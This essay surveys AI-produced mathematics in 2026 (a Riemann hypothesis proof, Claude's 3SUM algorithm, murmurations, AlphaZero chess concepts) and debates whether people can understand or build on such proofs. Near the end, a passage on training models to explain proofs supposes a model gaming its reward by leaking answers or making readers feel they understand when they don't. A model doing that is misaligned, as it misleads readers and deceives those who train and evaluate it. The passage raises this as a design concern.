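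The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the theorem on 20 November, just over six weeks after the theorem's release. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) has since given a prose proof of the generalized version. Number theorists now have little reason to cite the weaker theorem, so the main reason to study its proof is to learn the method.

### An algorithm that people made simpler

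The best example so far of digesting a machine's proof comes from two problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The second asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, so researchers hypothesized that it was impossible and used that hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

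Claude found an algorithm that refuted both hypotheses. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) explain that they then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it. Their paper gives exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous hidden overhead more than cancels that saving, so the algorithm is valuable for its method.

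The method multiplies two tables of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The result has N² entries, each a sum of D products. Suppose we want only a small share of these entries, scattered in no particular pattern. If we calculate each one separately, we can't share work between them, but the usual fast methods calculate every entry. The new algorithm follows Don Coppersmith's 1982 method but skips every step that contributes only to unwanted entries.

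Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this idea with other algebraic identities and failed. The AI succeeded by using an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which works because it lets many entries share the same intermediate results.

The two authors made the paper easier to read by leaving out much more complicated versions with slightly better exponents, and by avoiding the specialised language of tensors so that non-experts could follow. They also worked out what the algorithm implies for other problems. Earlier researchers had shown that a problem was hard by translating 3SUM or shortest paths into it. Some of those translations also work in the opposite direction, and these now give faster algorithms for dozens of problems, such as comparing two tree-shaped structures or packing a knapsack. The algorithm applies this widely because people had spent decades connecting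 the problems.

By 14 October there was a simpler proof. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, accept weaker exponents and reduce the central step to one identity. To calculate p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and choose any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃. For j = 1, 2 and 3, add up

(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ

and then subtract (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). The result is always p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. For example, take 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26 and let every x and y be 1. The three expressions are 11, 27 and −6, which add up to 32, and subtracting 2 × 3 leaves 26.

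The rule uses seven multiplications where the direct method uses two, but several entries can share the first six, because the x's and y's can be anything and so can hold data for other entries. If 81 entries share each of those six, the shared multiplications average 6/81 per entry. Each entry also needs its own final multiplication, for a total of about 1.07 instead of two. The algorithm applies this rule repeatedly, halving D each time and calculating only what the wanted entries need.

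Karingula and Lovett call the task "selected-entry matrix multiplication" and list open questions about it, such as how far it can be sped up and whether similar savings are possible when D is larger. A named task with a general method that speeds up a family of problems is a full-fledged abstraction, and this one came from a machine's proof. Karingula and Lovett also used a swarm of AI agents to explore possible simplifications, and refined the argument with ChatGPT and Codex.

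### Reading, writing and passing messages

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, argues that digesting AI-written proofs, even through close reading, cannot replace what mathematicians lose by not writing them. He says that people understand the proofs they have written much better than those they have only read or refereed, and that writing a proof creates the mental structures a mathematician needs for later ideas. This is one of his reasons for wanting mathematicians to reject AI altogether.

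One computer scientist's experience, described in *Even more on AI and math*, supports him. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro an open problem that the computer scientist had first posted in 2015, and in just under an hour it produced a proof of more than seven pages. The proof looked well written, but even the computer scientist could not see the intuition behind it or keep all its notation in mind. He thought ChatGPT had "powered through" where most people would have stopped to look for something simpler. He found it easier to prove the theorem himself, and his two-page proof establishes a slightly stronger result.

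The AI's proof still helped him by showing him which answer to aim for and giving him a reason to return to a problem he had failed to solve when he was younger. ChatGPT later gave useful criticism of his draft. He successfully digested the proof, but mostly by writing. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also did far more than read, since they redesigned the algorithm and wrote a long paper about it. Weinreich's objection is therefore strong if people only read AI proofs, but weaker if they rewrite them.

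But rewriting takes skills that people learn by proving things themselves. The computer scientist doubts that he could have found his proof without years of work on related results, and he wonders whether he would have done that work if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour. The successes so far don't resolve this part of the objection, because everyone involved trained before such a tool existed.

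Weinreich's second objection concerns the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map moves each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and we can undo it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture said that if we can undo a polynomial map on complex coordinates near every point, then a single inverse undoes it everywhere. In the summer of 2026 the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension but doesn't settle dimension 2. People can check the counterexample by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from.

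Tao posted a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog. Weinreich points out that, as Tao disclosed, the post reported thoughts that an AI had generated while Tao was writing it. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves on the other board. The novice is guaranteed a win and a loss, or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

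The comparison is fair as a warning, but it does not show that Tao had learned nothing. The novice would lose the next game if they played it alone, and mathematicians can apply a similar test. Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with correct attributions. Someone who had merely passed on an AI's explanation would soon get stuck on the audience's questions. Who first thought of an explanation also matters less if readers can verify and use it themselves. Karingula and Lovett relied heavily on AI, but anyone who remembers school algebra can check their algebraic identity.

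Still, Weinreich is right that a readable post is no longer evidence that its author understands the subject. A mathematician used to demonstrate understanding of a hard proof by writing a clear account of it. Talks and questions can replace that evidence, but they take much more time.

### 377 results in one day

The quasi-Riemann proof was one of 377 results in OpenAI's October release, by Quanta Magazine's count. *What the Machine Invented* counts 722 manuscripts, some of them 170 to 200 pages long, in 372 groups. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reported four days later that some of the papers had already needed correction or withdrawal, and that mathematicians feared for peer review.

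First Proof recruited three specialists for each of its ten problems, and they read solutions of at most twelve pages. At that rate, a careful reading of 372 groups of papers would take more than 1,100 specialists, and many of the papers are far longer. Weinreich says that journal editors often struggled to find a single referee even for excellent papers before AI papers began to arrive in large numbers. He also doubts that many people will want to check those papers, since the work sounds boring.

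AI can help people decide what to read. For *What the Machine Invented*, Ying Xie had an AI read 38 groups of papers, chosen because their problems were famous. From each group, the AI usually picked out up to three candidate devices, such as lemmas, constructions and inequalities, that might be useful elsewhere. Some appear to be new, but it was common for a device to be an established method used in a new setting or a known idea rediscovered without citation. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of Grothendieck's motives.

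One of the lemmas has already led to a further result. An OpenAI paper proved a lower bound on the size of certain three-layer circuits of AND and OR gates. Xie's survey reports that one of the paper's lemmas, combined with standard methods, gives a bound for every fixed number of layers, with the details to follow in a separate paper. OpenAI's theorem alone would not prove this, so someone has taken a method from the machine's proof as well as its conclusion. But this is only one case from 38 groups, and the other 334 groups are mostly about less famous problems.

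The quick successes are also a poor guide to the rest because the experts already knew the problem or the techniques well. Dunn and Radziwiłł found their own techniques in the quasi-Riemann proof. Vassilevska Williams had helped build the theory connecting 3SUM to other problems, and the computer scientist had posed his problem himself. A proof is easiest to digest when an expert already knows most of what is in it, but such a proof is also less likely to contain an unfamiliar concept. The Unique Games proof seems to contain something new, and even Moshkovitz found it hard to follow.

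None of these results has reached the textbooks yet, but two months is far too soon to expect that. Noether's simpler proof of Lasker's theorem came sixteen years after his. Mathematicians also don't need to digest every result. Many good papers by human mathematicians have never been cited, and mathematics has grown from the papers that others took up. With hundreds of results arriving at once, the greater risk is that a proof with a valuable new concept goes unread among many that have none.

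## Can AI produce abstractions that people can learn?

Mathematicians would have less need to extract concepts from machine proofs if AI systems supplied concepts that people could learn directly. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, expects them to do so soon. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports that he ended his prize lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians by predicting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. He argues that AI works inside frameworks that people have built, and that nothing it has done shows it can invent new ones.

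### What would settle the dispute?

Tsimerman's argument is mostly an extrapolation. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he answers colleagues who doubt that AI will ever build theories. He says people first claimed that a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, and then that a machine that could solve contest problems would never do research. He expects the new doubt to prove wrong too. But developers could train AI to solve contest problems and write proofs because graders can mark the answers and programs can check the proofs. Nobody has a comparable test for a good definition. Before the October and November proofs, Greg Burnham, who studies AI capabilities at the research group Epoch AI, told Understanding AI that the evidence fits both continued progress and a limit short of building new theories.

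Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, such as its error in predicting the next word. In his main argument, Klainerman asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. He adds that models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to them. Bessis describes the same gap, writing that mathematicians rely on a "secret math" of intuitions and mental techniques that never reaches the curriculum.

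AI can probably learn to invent abstractions without a loss function that rewards them directly, since people invented calculus without one. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) jokes that humanity's last "pretrain" was hundreds of thousands of years ago, and all of science has come since. Evolution rewarded survival, and the ability to invent calculus was a by-product. A system can also invent definitions while trying to prove a hard theorem. Cook's short proof of the pigeonhole principle needed new variables, so a system rewarded only for short proofs would still gain by inventing them. But it would have no reason to prefer definitions that people can use.

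Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, makes the objection more precise by arguing that the hard part is choosing what kind of object to look for, such as a set of points or an algorithm. Once someone has made that choice, a program can propose candidates and score them. Alan Turing made such a choice in 1936 when he decided that mathematics could study the routine of a human clerk following a rulebook, which led to the Turing machine.

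Another of Gangloff's examples is entropy. In the 1950s, mathematicians had no way to tell whether two random processes, such as endless tosses of a fair coin and of a fair three-sided coin, were mathematically the same. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy from physics to answer this. The ordinary coin produces 1 bit of information per toss and the three-sided one about 1.58, so the processes differ. Gangloff thinks an AI that could experiment on simulated physical systems might learn to borrow concepts in this way.

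He says that current systems recombine known pieces, but admits that this is a conjecture based on their results up to August. The new construction in October's Unique Games proof is some evidence against it. But the construction relies on codes, which are familiar in such proofs, so it is not a choice like Turing's.

If an AI introduced a definition and mathematicians then used it on other problems, that would be clear evidence against Klainerman. Tsimerman's view would lose support if AI systems proved ever harder theorems for several more years and nobody adopted a definition of theirs. Yu Deng, who also won a Fields Medal in July, holds a third view that is harder to test. He told reporters that people will supply new theories while AI handles the technical details, and that "we'll redefine what are technical details" as it improves. If an AI began to write good definitions, a defender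 of this view could always reclassify those as details too.

### The slope of a knot

Machines have already prompted people to define new concepts. The best-documented case concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. A knot's signature is a whole number calculated using algebra. The space around many knots also has a natural curved geometry, with measurements such as volume. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an unknown link between the algebra and the geometry, so they trained a neural network to predict signatures from a long list of geometric measurements. The network's accuracy showed that a link existed.

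They then calculated how sensitive the network's prediction was to a small change in each measurement. It was most sensitive to three of them, and a second network that received only those three was almost as accurate. All three describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. If we cut this surface open and flatten it, we get a parallelogram. One side runs along the knot and the other goes around it, and we can write the two sides as complex numbers λ and μ.

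The mathematicians found that the real part of λ/μ closely tracks the signature, and they named it the natural slope. It is 0 when the parallelogram is a rectangle and moves away from 0 as the parallelogram leans. For a knot called 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.284 + 0.515i, so the slope is about −18.6. This is close to −16, which is twice the knot's signature of −8.

Mathematicians, not the network, wrote this formula. In *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain that they defined the slope because machine learning had revealed a curved relationship between the signature and the real part of μ. They first conjectured that the slope and twice the signature differ by at most a constant times the volume, plus another constant. This agreed with several large datasets, but they found counterexamples by repeatedly twisting three strands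 of a knot. They then proved a corrected version, in which the bound on the difference also depends on how narrow the space around the knot becomes.

The theorem has uses beyond the original question. For example, it gives a lower bound on the complexity of the surfaces in four-dimensional space that have the knot as their edge. Davies and colleagues believe nobody had obtained such information from this geometry before.

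Google DeepMind (2021) says its methods guided one of the mathematicians, Marc Lackenby, to the new quantity. That is fair, but they guided him only by providing evidence that a relationship existed and a shortlist of three measurements. People chose the question and the initial list of measurements, defined the slope, refuted their own conjecture and proved the theorem. Mathematicians have used computers to look for patterns in much this way for decades.

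### Murmurations

A second case began with a similar hint and has led to a much larger theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists expect about p solutions modulo a prime p, and write aₚ for p minus the actual number. The example curve has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a₁₁ = −5. A curve's rank measures how many solutions it has in fractions, and is 0 if there are only finitely many.

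He, Lee and colleagues found a new pattern in these numbers in 2022, as they recount in *Murmurations* (2026). They had trained a simple model to predict a curve's rank from its aₚ values, and it separated rank 0 from rank 1 with about 96 per cent precision. The values therefore had to be distributed differently for the two ranks, so the natural next step was to compare their averages.

The average aₚ for curves of a given rank rises and falls in waves as p increases. One would expect curves of higher rank to have a lower average at every prime, because they tend to have more solutions. Among curves whose conductor, a measure of complexity, is between 200 and 400, the average for odd ranks is −2.26 at p = 13 and +1.51 at p = 53, while the average for even ranks is +0.77 and −1.48 at the same primes. The peaks stay in the same places if one scales up the conductors and the primes together.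 The discoverers called the waves murmurations, after the patterns large flocks of birds make in flight.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, showed the same waves without information about rank. More elaborate tools also detected the waves, but their output mostly reflected quantities number theorists already knew. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that someone could have spotted murmurations in the data available in the 1950s. Nobody had thought to plot the relevant average until machine learning gave them a reason to.

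The explanations came from people. In *Murmurations and explicit formulas*, Cowan (2023) suggested that the waves come from a known formula that expresses the aₚ values through the zeros of the curve's L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function. If the zeros for many curves follow a similar pattern, their waves reinforce each other in the average. He also examined a family of L-functions whose zeros have no clear structure and found no murmurations there.

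Peter Sarnak then used the observation to define the murmuration density, which also averages over nearby primes. *Murmurations of quadratic Hecke L-functions of the Gaussian field* (2026) explains that this density connects murmurations to earlier work on the lowest zeros of L-functions. That work had found an abrupt change between two kinds of behaviour, and the density describes the transition.

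Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for the wave in modular forms, a family that includes the L-functions of elliptic curves. In the case closest to elliptic curves, the wave depends on y, the prime divided by the conductor. The formula contains a multiple of √(4y − r²) for every whole number r from 1 up to 2√y, so a new term starts as y passes ¼, 1, 2¼ and so on. *Murmurations in the depth aspect* (2026) describes her calculation as the main template for others. In *On murmurations* (2026), Nelson, Ross and colleagues found and repaired several gaps in her published proof, including a factor missing from a sum, and proved one of her results without assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

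For elliptic curves themselves, mathematicians have proved only partial results about murmurations without relying on unproved assumptions. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) shows that one of these results still holds when averaged over a much narrower range of coefficients. The paper began as undergraduate work at Princeton, and Kumar states that he wrote it without AI.

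Murmurations are a good concept by Asvin G.'s tests. They have breadth, because people have found them in many families of L-functions, and they have led to new questions, such as which families have them. An undergraduate can learn the theory and add to it. But the machine found a regularity in data, while people chose what to average, named the pattern, defined its density and proved the theorems. Neither this case nor the natural slope confirms Tsimerman's prediction that AI will propose the definitions itself.

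### What the search left over

Automated tools did far more of the proving in the Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024. The project studied the simplest laws that an operation ◇ can obey, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times, so there are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions about whether one law implies another.

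One law does not imply another if some operation obeys only the first. For example, on the numbers 0, 1 and 2, let x ◇ y be the difference between x and y, ignoring its sign. Swapping x and y never changes the result, but regrouping can, because (1 ◇ 1) ◇ 2 = 2 while 1 ◇ (1 ◇ 2) = 0. So the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Programs that searched through operations on small sets, together with automated theorem provers, answered the great majority of the questions.

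Searching through finite tables could not settle some of the remaining questions, because one law can imply another for every finite table and still fail to imply it for some infinite one. This can happen because a function from a finite set to itself that never repeats a value must take every value, while a function from an infinite set to itself need not. For example, adding 1 to each of 0, 1, 2, … never repeats a value and never gives 0.

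Participants therefore worked out ways to build infinite tables. A greedy construction starts with a few entries and adds the others one at a time, bringing in new elements when necessary. The hard part is finding rules that prevent later entries from breaking the law. For other questions, participants modified or extended a table that already obeyed the law. By April 2025 they had answered every question and checked the answers in Lean.

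The greedy construction settled many questions, so it is a method in its own right. People might not have looked for it if the programs had not already settled the easier cases. This supports Deng's hope that automation will leave people with the conceptual work. But the project relied mainly on an older kind of theorem prover, and language models contributed little. Today's models might find such constructions without help, and then no unsolved cases would remain to prompt people to look for them.

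### A program's definition

Programs have also written definitions themselves. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR combined known concepts into new ones, including what he called refactorable numbers. A number is refactorable if it is divisible by the number of divisors it has. For example, 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), and it is divisible by 6. Colton made conjectures about these numbers, and in 2002 Joshua Zelinsky proved that no three consecutive numbers are all refactorable.

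Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined refactorable numbers in 1990, but HR still produced a definition that people found worth studying. The definition is easy to learn, though it leads mainly to questions about refactorable numbers themselves. The example also fits Gangloff's objection, since Colton had built HR to search for definitions of this kind.

The Unique Games construction is a stronger candidate for a concept that an AI introduced and people adopt. It would have to help researchers prove theorems about other problems, and two months is too short to judge whether it will. The 3SUM algorithm is a mixed case, because Claude found the method but people named the general task it performs.

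### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Chess provides the most direct test of whether people can learn a concept that a machine developed alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games, so Klainerman's point about finished texts does not apply to it. In a 2025 PNAS study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

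AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the positions along the line of play that AlphaZero selected with those along lines it had searched but not selected. They looked for weights that would consistently give the selected line a higher score. Suppose each list had only two numbers, (0.9, 0.2) for a selected line and (0.3, 0.2) for a rejected one. The weights (1, 0) would give scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the same weights also worked for many other positions, they would be a candidate concept.

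Most candidate concepts failed the next test, whether another player could learn them. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated one concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same type. They also discarded concepts that seemed common in human games.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, though by very different amounts. The study had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. The result is still reasonable evidence that experts can learn something from a machine's concepts.

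The implications for mathematics are less clear. The grandmasters saw moves but received no name, definition or explanation for the concepts behind them, so they may have gained only what Asvin G. calls an implicit concept, a better sense of which moves to consider first. That is enough to win a game, but a mathematician also needs to state a concept so that others can use it in proofs. Chess also has fixed rules, so AlphaZero never had to invent a new kind of object, which Gangloff considers the hard part.

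### Could an AI explain its proofs on request?

If AI systems could explain whatever they prove, it would matter less who wrote the definitions. Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides who can lead a reader to any answer and explain it. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and would get to work at once, because they would still have to understand the answers. An optimist can argue that we are close to having such guides, because no system can find a long proof by trying every path. Something must have directed the search, and we could ask the system what it was.

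This may not work, because a search can be directed by a pattern in a network's weights that the system can't put into words, as AlphaZero shows. A system that can prove a theorem may also explain it badly. The text that Alpöge generated from the Riemann proof was unreadable, and the best system in First Proof's third batch did much better on correctness than on exposition. An explanation also can't supply an idea that the proof lacks. If there is no short reason why 7,825 is the threshold for Pythagorean triples, an accurate explanation could only describe the computation.

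A program can check part of an explanation. If a guide claims that a theorem follows easily from one key lemma, Lean can confirm that the lemma implies the theorem, and the length of that deduction is some evidence of how easy the step is. Such checks would catch false explanations and could reveal that a written account describes a different argument from the formal proof. But no program can confirm that the lemma is the part worth remembering, or that an analogy will help a particular reader. Unlike the validity of a proof, the usefulness of an explanation depends on the reader, and one that helps a number theorist may be useless to a student.

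Developers could still train for good explanations by measuring what readers learn from them. The AlphaZero study used a simple version of this when it kept only the concepts that improved a weaker player. In mathematics, a weaker model could read an explanation and then try related problems, and the model that wrote it would get a reward if the weaker model improved. The problems would have to be new to both models, or the writer could earn the reward by including the answers. A more basic difficulty is that an explanation that helps a model may be useless to a person, because a model can absorb a thousand pages of dense notation.

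Human readers would give a better but much slower signal. Windows on Theory points out that undergraduates now routinely learn general relativity and quantum mechanics, which took the most brilliant scientists and mathematicians hundreds of years to develop. Teachers improved their explanations partly by seeing where students got stuck. An AI that answers questions from thousands of readers could collect the same information faster than any textbook author. But if developers reward it for satisfied readers, it may learn to make people feel that they understand even when they don't.

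A fairer test would measure what readers can do after studying an explanation. For the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists could study an AI's explanation of the repeated theta lifts and then try to use the lifts on a problem that no AI had solved.

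## What can be built on a theorem whose proof nobody understands?

Since 20 November, number theorists who had assumed the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version have been able to drop that assumption wherever Alpöge's theorems cover it, even if they never learn how repeated theta lifts work. If enough of mathematics works this way, an unreadable proof harms mathematicians less than it seems to.

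### Theorems that lost their "if"

In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers, but he could guarantee its speed only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2^340 by 341 also leaves 1, even though 341 equals 11 × 31, so Miller's test keeps halving the exponent. Dividing 2^170 by 341 leaves 1 again, but dividing 2^85 leaves 32. For a prime p, a number whose square leaves remainder 1 must itself leave 1 or p − 1. The square of 32 leaves 1 on division by 341, but 32 is neither 1 nor 340, so 341 is not prime.

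Some composite numbers pass this test with 2 and fail only with a larger number. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd composite n fails with some number up to 2(ln n)². For a 300-digit n, that means trying fewer than a million values. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that doesn't depend on the hypothesis, but the running time of its best version grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of digits, compared with the fourth power for Miller's test. A proof of the hypothesis would make Miller's guarantee unconditional, but this would change little in practice, because programmers already try about 50 random values and accept a chance of error below 10⁻³⁰.

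The gain is larger for class numbers. In the system of numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 factors both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails in such a system. It is 1 when factorisation is unique, and 2 in this example. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that only finitely many systems built on the square root of a negative number share any given class number. Hans Heilbronn completed the proof in 1934. Erich Hecke had already derived the conjecture from the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and Heilbronn derived it from the assumption that the hypothesis is false.

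The theorem was therefore true either way, but its proof gave no method for listing the systems, because the second half depended on a hypothetical zero that nobody could locate. By 2004 Mark Watkins had found complete lists for class numbers up to 100, using other methods and months of computing. Samuel Holmin and colleagues later counted the systems for every odd class number up to a million, assuming the generalized hypothesis. Their table is now a theorem, without any recomputation.

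Other consequences were less urgent, because number theorists had found ways to avoid assuming the hypothesis. In 1997, four mathematicians proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, assuming the generalized hypothesis. Harald Helfgott announced a proof without that assumption in 2013, but his argument was much longer. The 1997 paper now provides a second proof. In all these cases, the later work uses a fact about zeros as one step in an argument that people already understand, and it makes no difference how anyone proved that fact.

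### Mathematics in parts

Mathematicians also ordinarily use theorems as black boxes. In a 2020 essay on modularity, the logician Jeremy Avigad compares mathematics to other complex systems that can be divided into loosely connected parts, such as large computer programs. The statement of a theorem serves as its interface, so people can cite it without knowing the proof, and others can improve the proof without affecting work that depends on the statement. The Riemann code is an extreme example. When Anthropic's team cut it from 17 million lines to 76,000, nobody who had cited the theorem had to revise their work.

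Mathematicians can build on a theorem only if they can trust it, and a formal proof makes that easier. Rubinstein checked the Riemann code on his university's servers and published his scripts so that others can repeat the check. Mathematicians seldom have such good evidence for a theorem outside their own specialty.

Avigad's account explains why citing a theorem is reasonable, but programmers know that modularity has a drawback, because an interface hides whatever its designer left out. The proof of a theorem often establishes more than the statement records, which is why papers sometimes cite "the proof of Theorem 3" instead of Theorem 3. A recent example is the lemma in OpenAI's circuit paper that led to bounds for more layers, which nobody could have obtained by citing the theorem.

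### The theorem that hardly anyone has read

Since the 1980s, group theorists have depended on a proof that almost nobody has read in full. A group can be thought of as a collection of shuffles of some objects, such that performing one shuffle after another, or undoing one, always gives a shuffle in the collection. Simple groups are those that do not break down into smaller groups, so they play the role that primes play for whole numbers. One example is the group of 60 reorderings that prevents a general formula for equations of degree 5.

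The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The proof starts with a hypothetical smallest group missing from the list, splits the possibilities into many cases according to the elements that undo themselves when applied twice, and shows in each case that the group is on the list after all or cannot exist. About a hundred authors wrote it in hundreds of articles totaling well over 10,000 pages.

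People who have read almost none of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups use the result constantly. It implies that two well-chosen elements are enough to generate any finite simple group, and the only known proof of this goes through the classification's list family by family. It also implies that if a group of shuffles can send any six cards to any six positions in any order, it contains at least half of all possible shuffles. Again, nobody knows a proof that avoids the classification. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, in only slightly longer than polynomial time. His analysis relied on the classification, but László Pyber soon found one that did not. A theorem used without understanding its proof can therefore also help people reach a result that they later prove without it.

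In these examples, mathematicians have turned the statement into a method. A group theorist can now prove a theorem about all finite groups by reducing it to simple ones and then checking the list, and people who came after the classification learned to think this way. This supports black-box use more strongly than anything the Riemann hypothesis has yet provided, but it depends on the kind of statement. A complete list of basic objects gives later mathematicians a starting point, whereas the fact that 7,825 is the threshold for Pythagorean triples does not.

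The classification also shows what can go wrong. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but he relied on an unfinished manuscript about one class of groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages. For about twenty years, people had been citing a theorem with a gap in its proof, which a formal proof would have revealed at once.

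Fewer and fewer people could have repaired a second hole. Young mathematicians had little reason to enter a field whose main problem was officially solved, and the people who understood the whole argument were growing old. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore set out to write a single, simpler proof. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. Others joined the project, and the tenth volume came out in 2023. In 2011 Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also published a 350-page outline of part of the original proof to guide later readers.

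Certainty is only one reason to preserve the argument. In 1974, while ruling out one possible kind of simple group, Solomon found a configuration that looked like a real group until surprisingly late in the argument, when it led to a contradiction. Topologists later realised that it describes real objects, though not groups. These objects are now central examples in the theory of fusion systems, which studies the patterns of matching pieces inside groups. Someone who had only the statement of the classification would have known that no such group exists, but would have had no reason to look for these objects.

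The Riemann proof is safer to use without understanding than the classification, but fewer people can explain it. Users of the classification could ask an expert. Tao took some comfort that the Riemann proof at least has a human author who can help others digest it, although Alpöge himself is still learning much of the mathematics.

### An oracle called PYTHIAGORA

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav considered the extreme case, a machine named PYTHIAGORA that immediately answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Enayat explains that if people proved theorems only to find out what is true, such a machine would let them stop proving and spend their time on conjectures. Rav thought this would be a disaster, because proofs contain the methods, constructions and connections from which further mathematics comes. For him, the essence of mathematics was "inventing methods, tools, strategies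 and concepts".

Rav's conclusion is right about anyone who stops at the machine's answer, but the machine would be a better source of methods than he acknowledged. We could ask it whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most 3,000 characters. If it does, we could ask whether the first character of such a proof is in the first half of the available symbols, then keep halving the remaining symbols until we find the character. With 128 symbols, each character takes seven questions, so 21,000 questions are enough to extract a complete proof. We could also ask whether some definition of at most 100 characters would halve the total length of the proofs of fifty given theorems, and then extract the definition the same way.

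The hard part would be knowing which questions to ask. We can ask for a short proof or a definition that saves space because those are exact requirements, but nobody can state exactly what makes a concept fruitful. Enayat observes that present AI systems already go beyond the verdicts of Rav's machine by also supplying lemmas, analogies and alternative explanations. He still expects certified but esoteric proofs to multiply much faster than methods people can use. He compares this to Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which an academic discipline studies an alien ocean for decades and largely fails to understand it.

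### Is it a proof at all?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede would not call the Riemann code a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs must be intelligible and that experts must be able to share the ideas in them. They think a proof is special because it gives readers reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. They admit that mathematicians trust one another's tools in practice, and that published proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but they hold that a reader can in principle always go back and check an argument alone.

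By that standard, Lean's check of 17 million lines looks more like testimony, as Tymoczko argued in 1979 about relying on a computer's result. But most people who cite the classification of finite simple groups also rely on testimony, and on a weaker kind, because no program has checked the journal articles they trust. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun Rubinstein's checks without trusting him. De Toffoli and Duede have identified something valuable that the code lacks, but their definition doesn't affect what someone can safely deduce from the theorem, so it is not an objection to using the theorem as a black box.

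Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have value. They reason that a correct proof may establish something nobody has reason to care about, or may fail to show why an interesting statement is true, while flawed arguments have sometimes advanced mathematics. They mention work by Poincaré and Cauchy, and Kempe's failed proof of the four colour theorem would also fit. In their view, a proof's value lies mainly in what people do to produce it, such as choosing definitions and developing techniques, rather than in the finished text.

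They therefore conclude that a proof no mathematician can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing. But they grant that just knowing whether a theorem is true can be valuable, because the theorem may help prove others. This accounts for everything in the class number and primality examples. We can reconcile the two claims by separating the value of a proof from the value of a theorem. Almost nobody learned anything from the Riemann code the day it appeared, but it immediately turned a table of class numbers into established fact.

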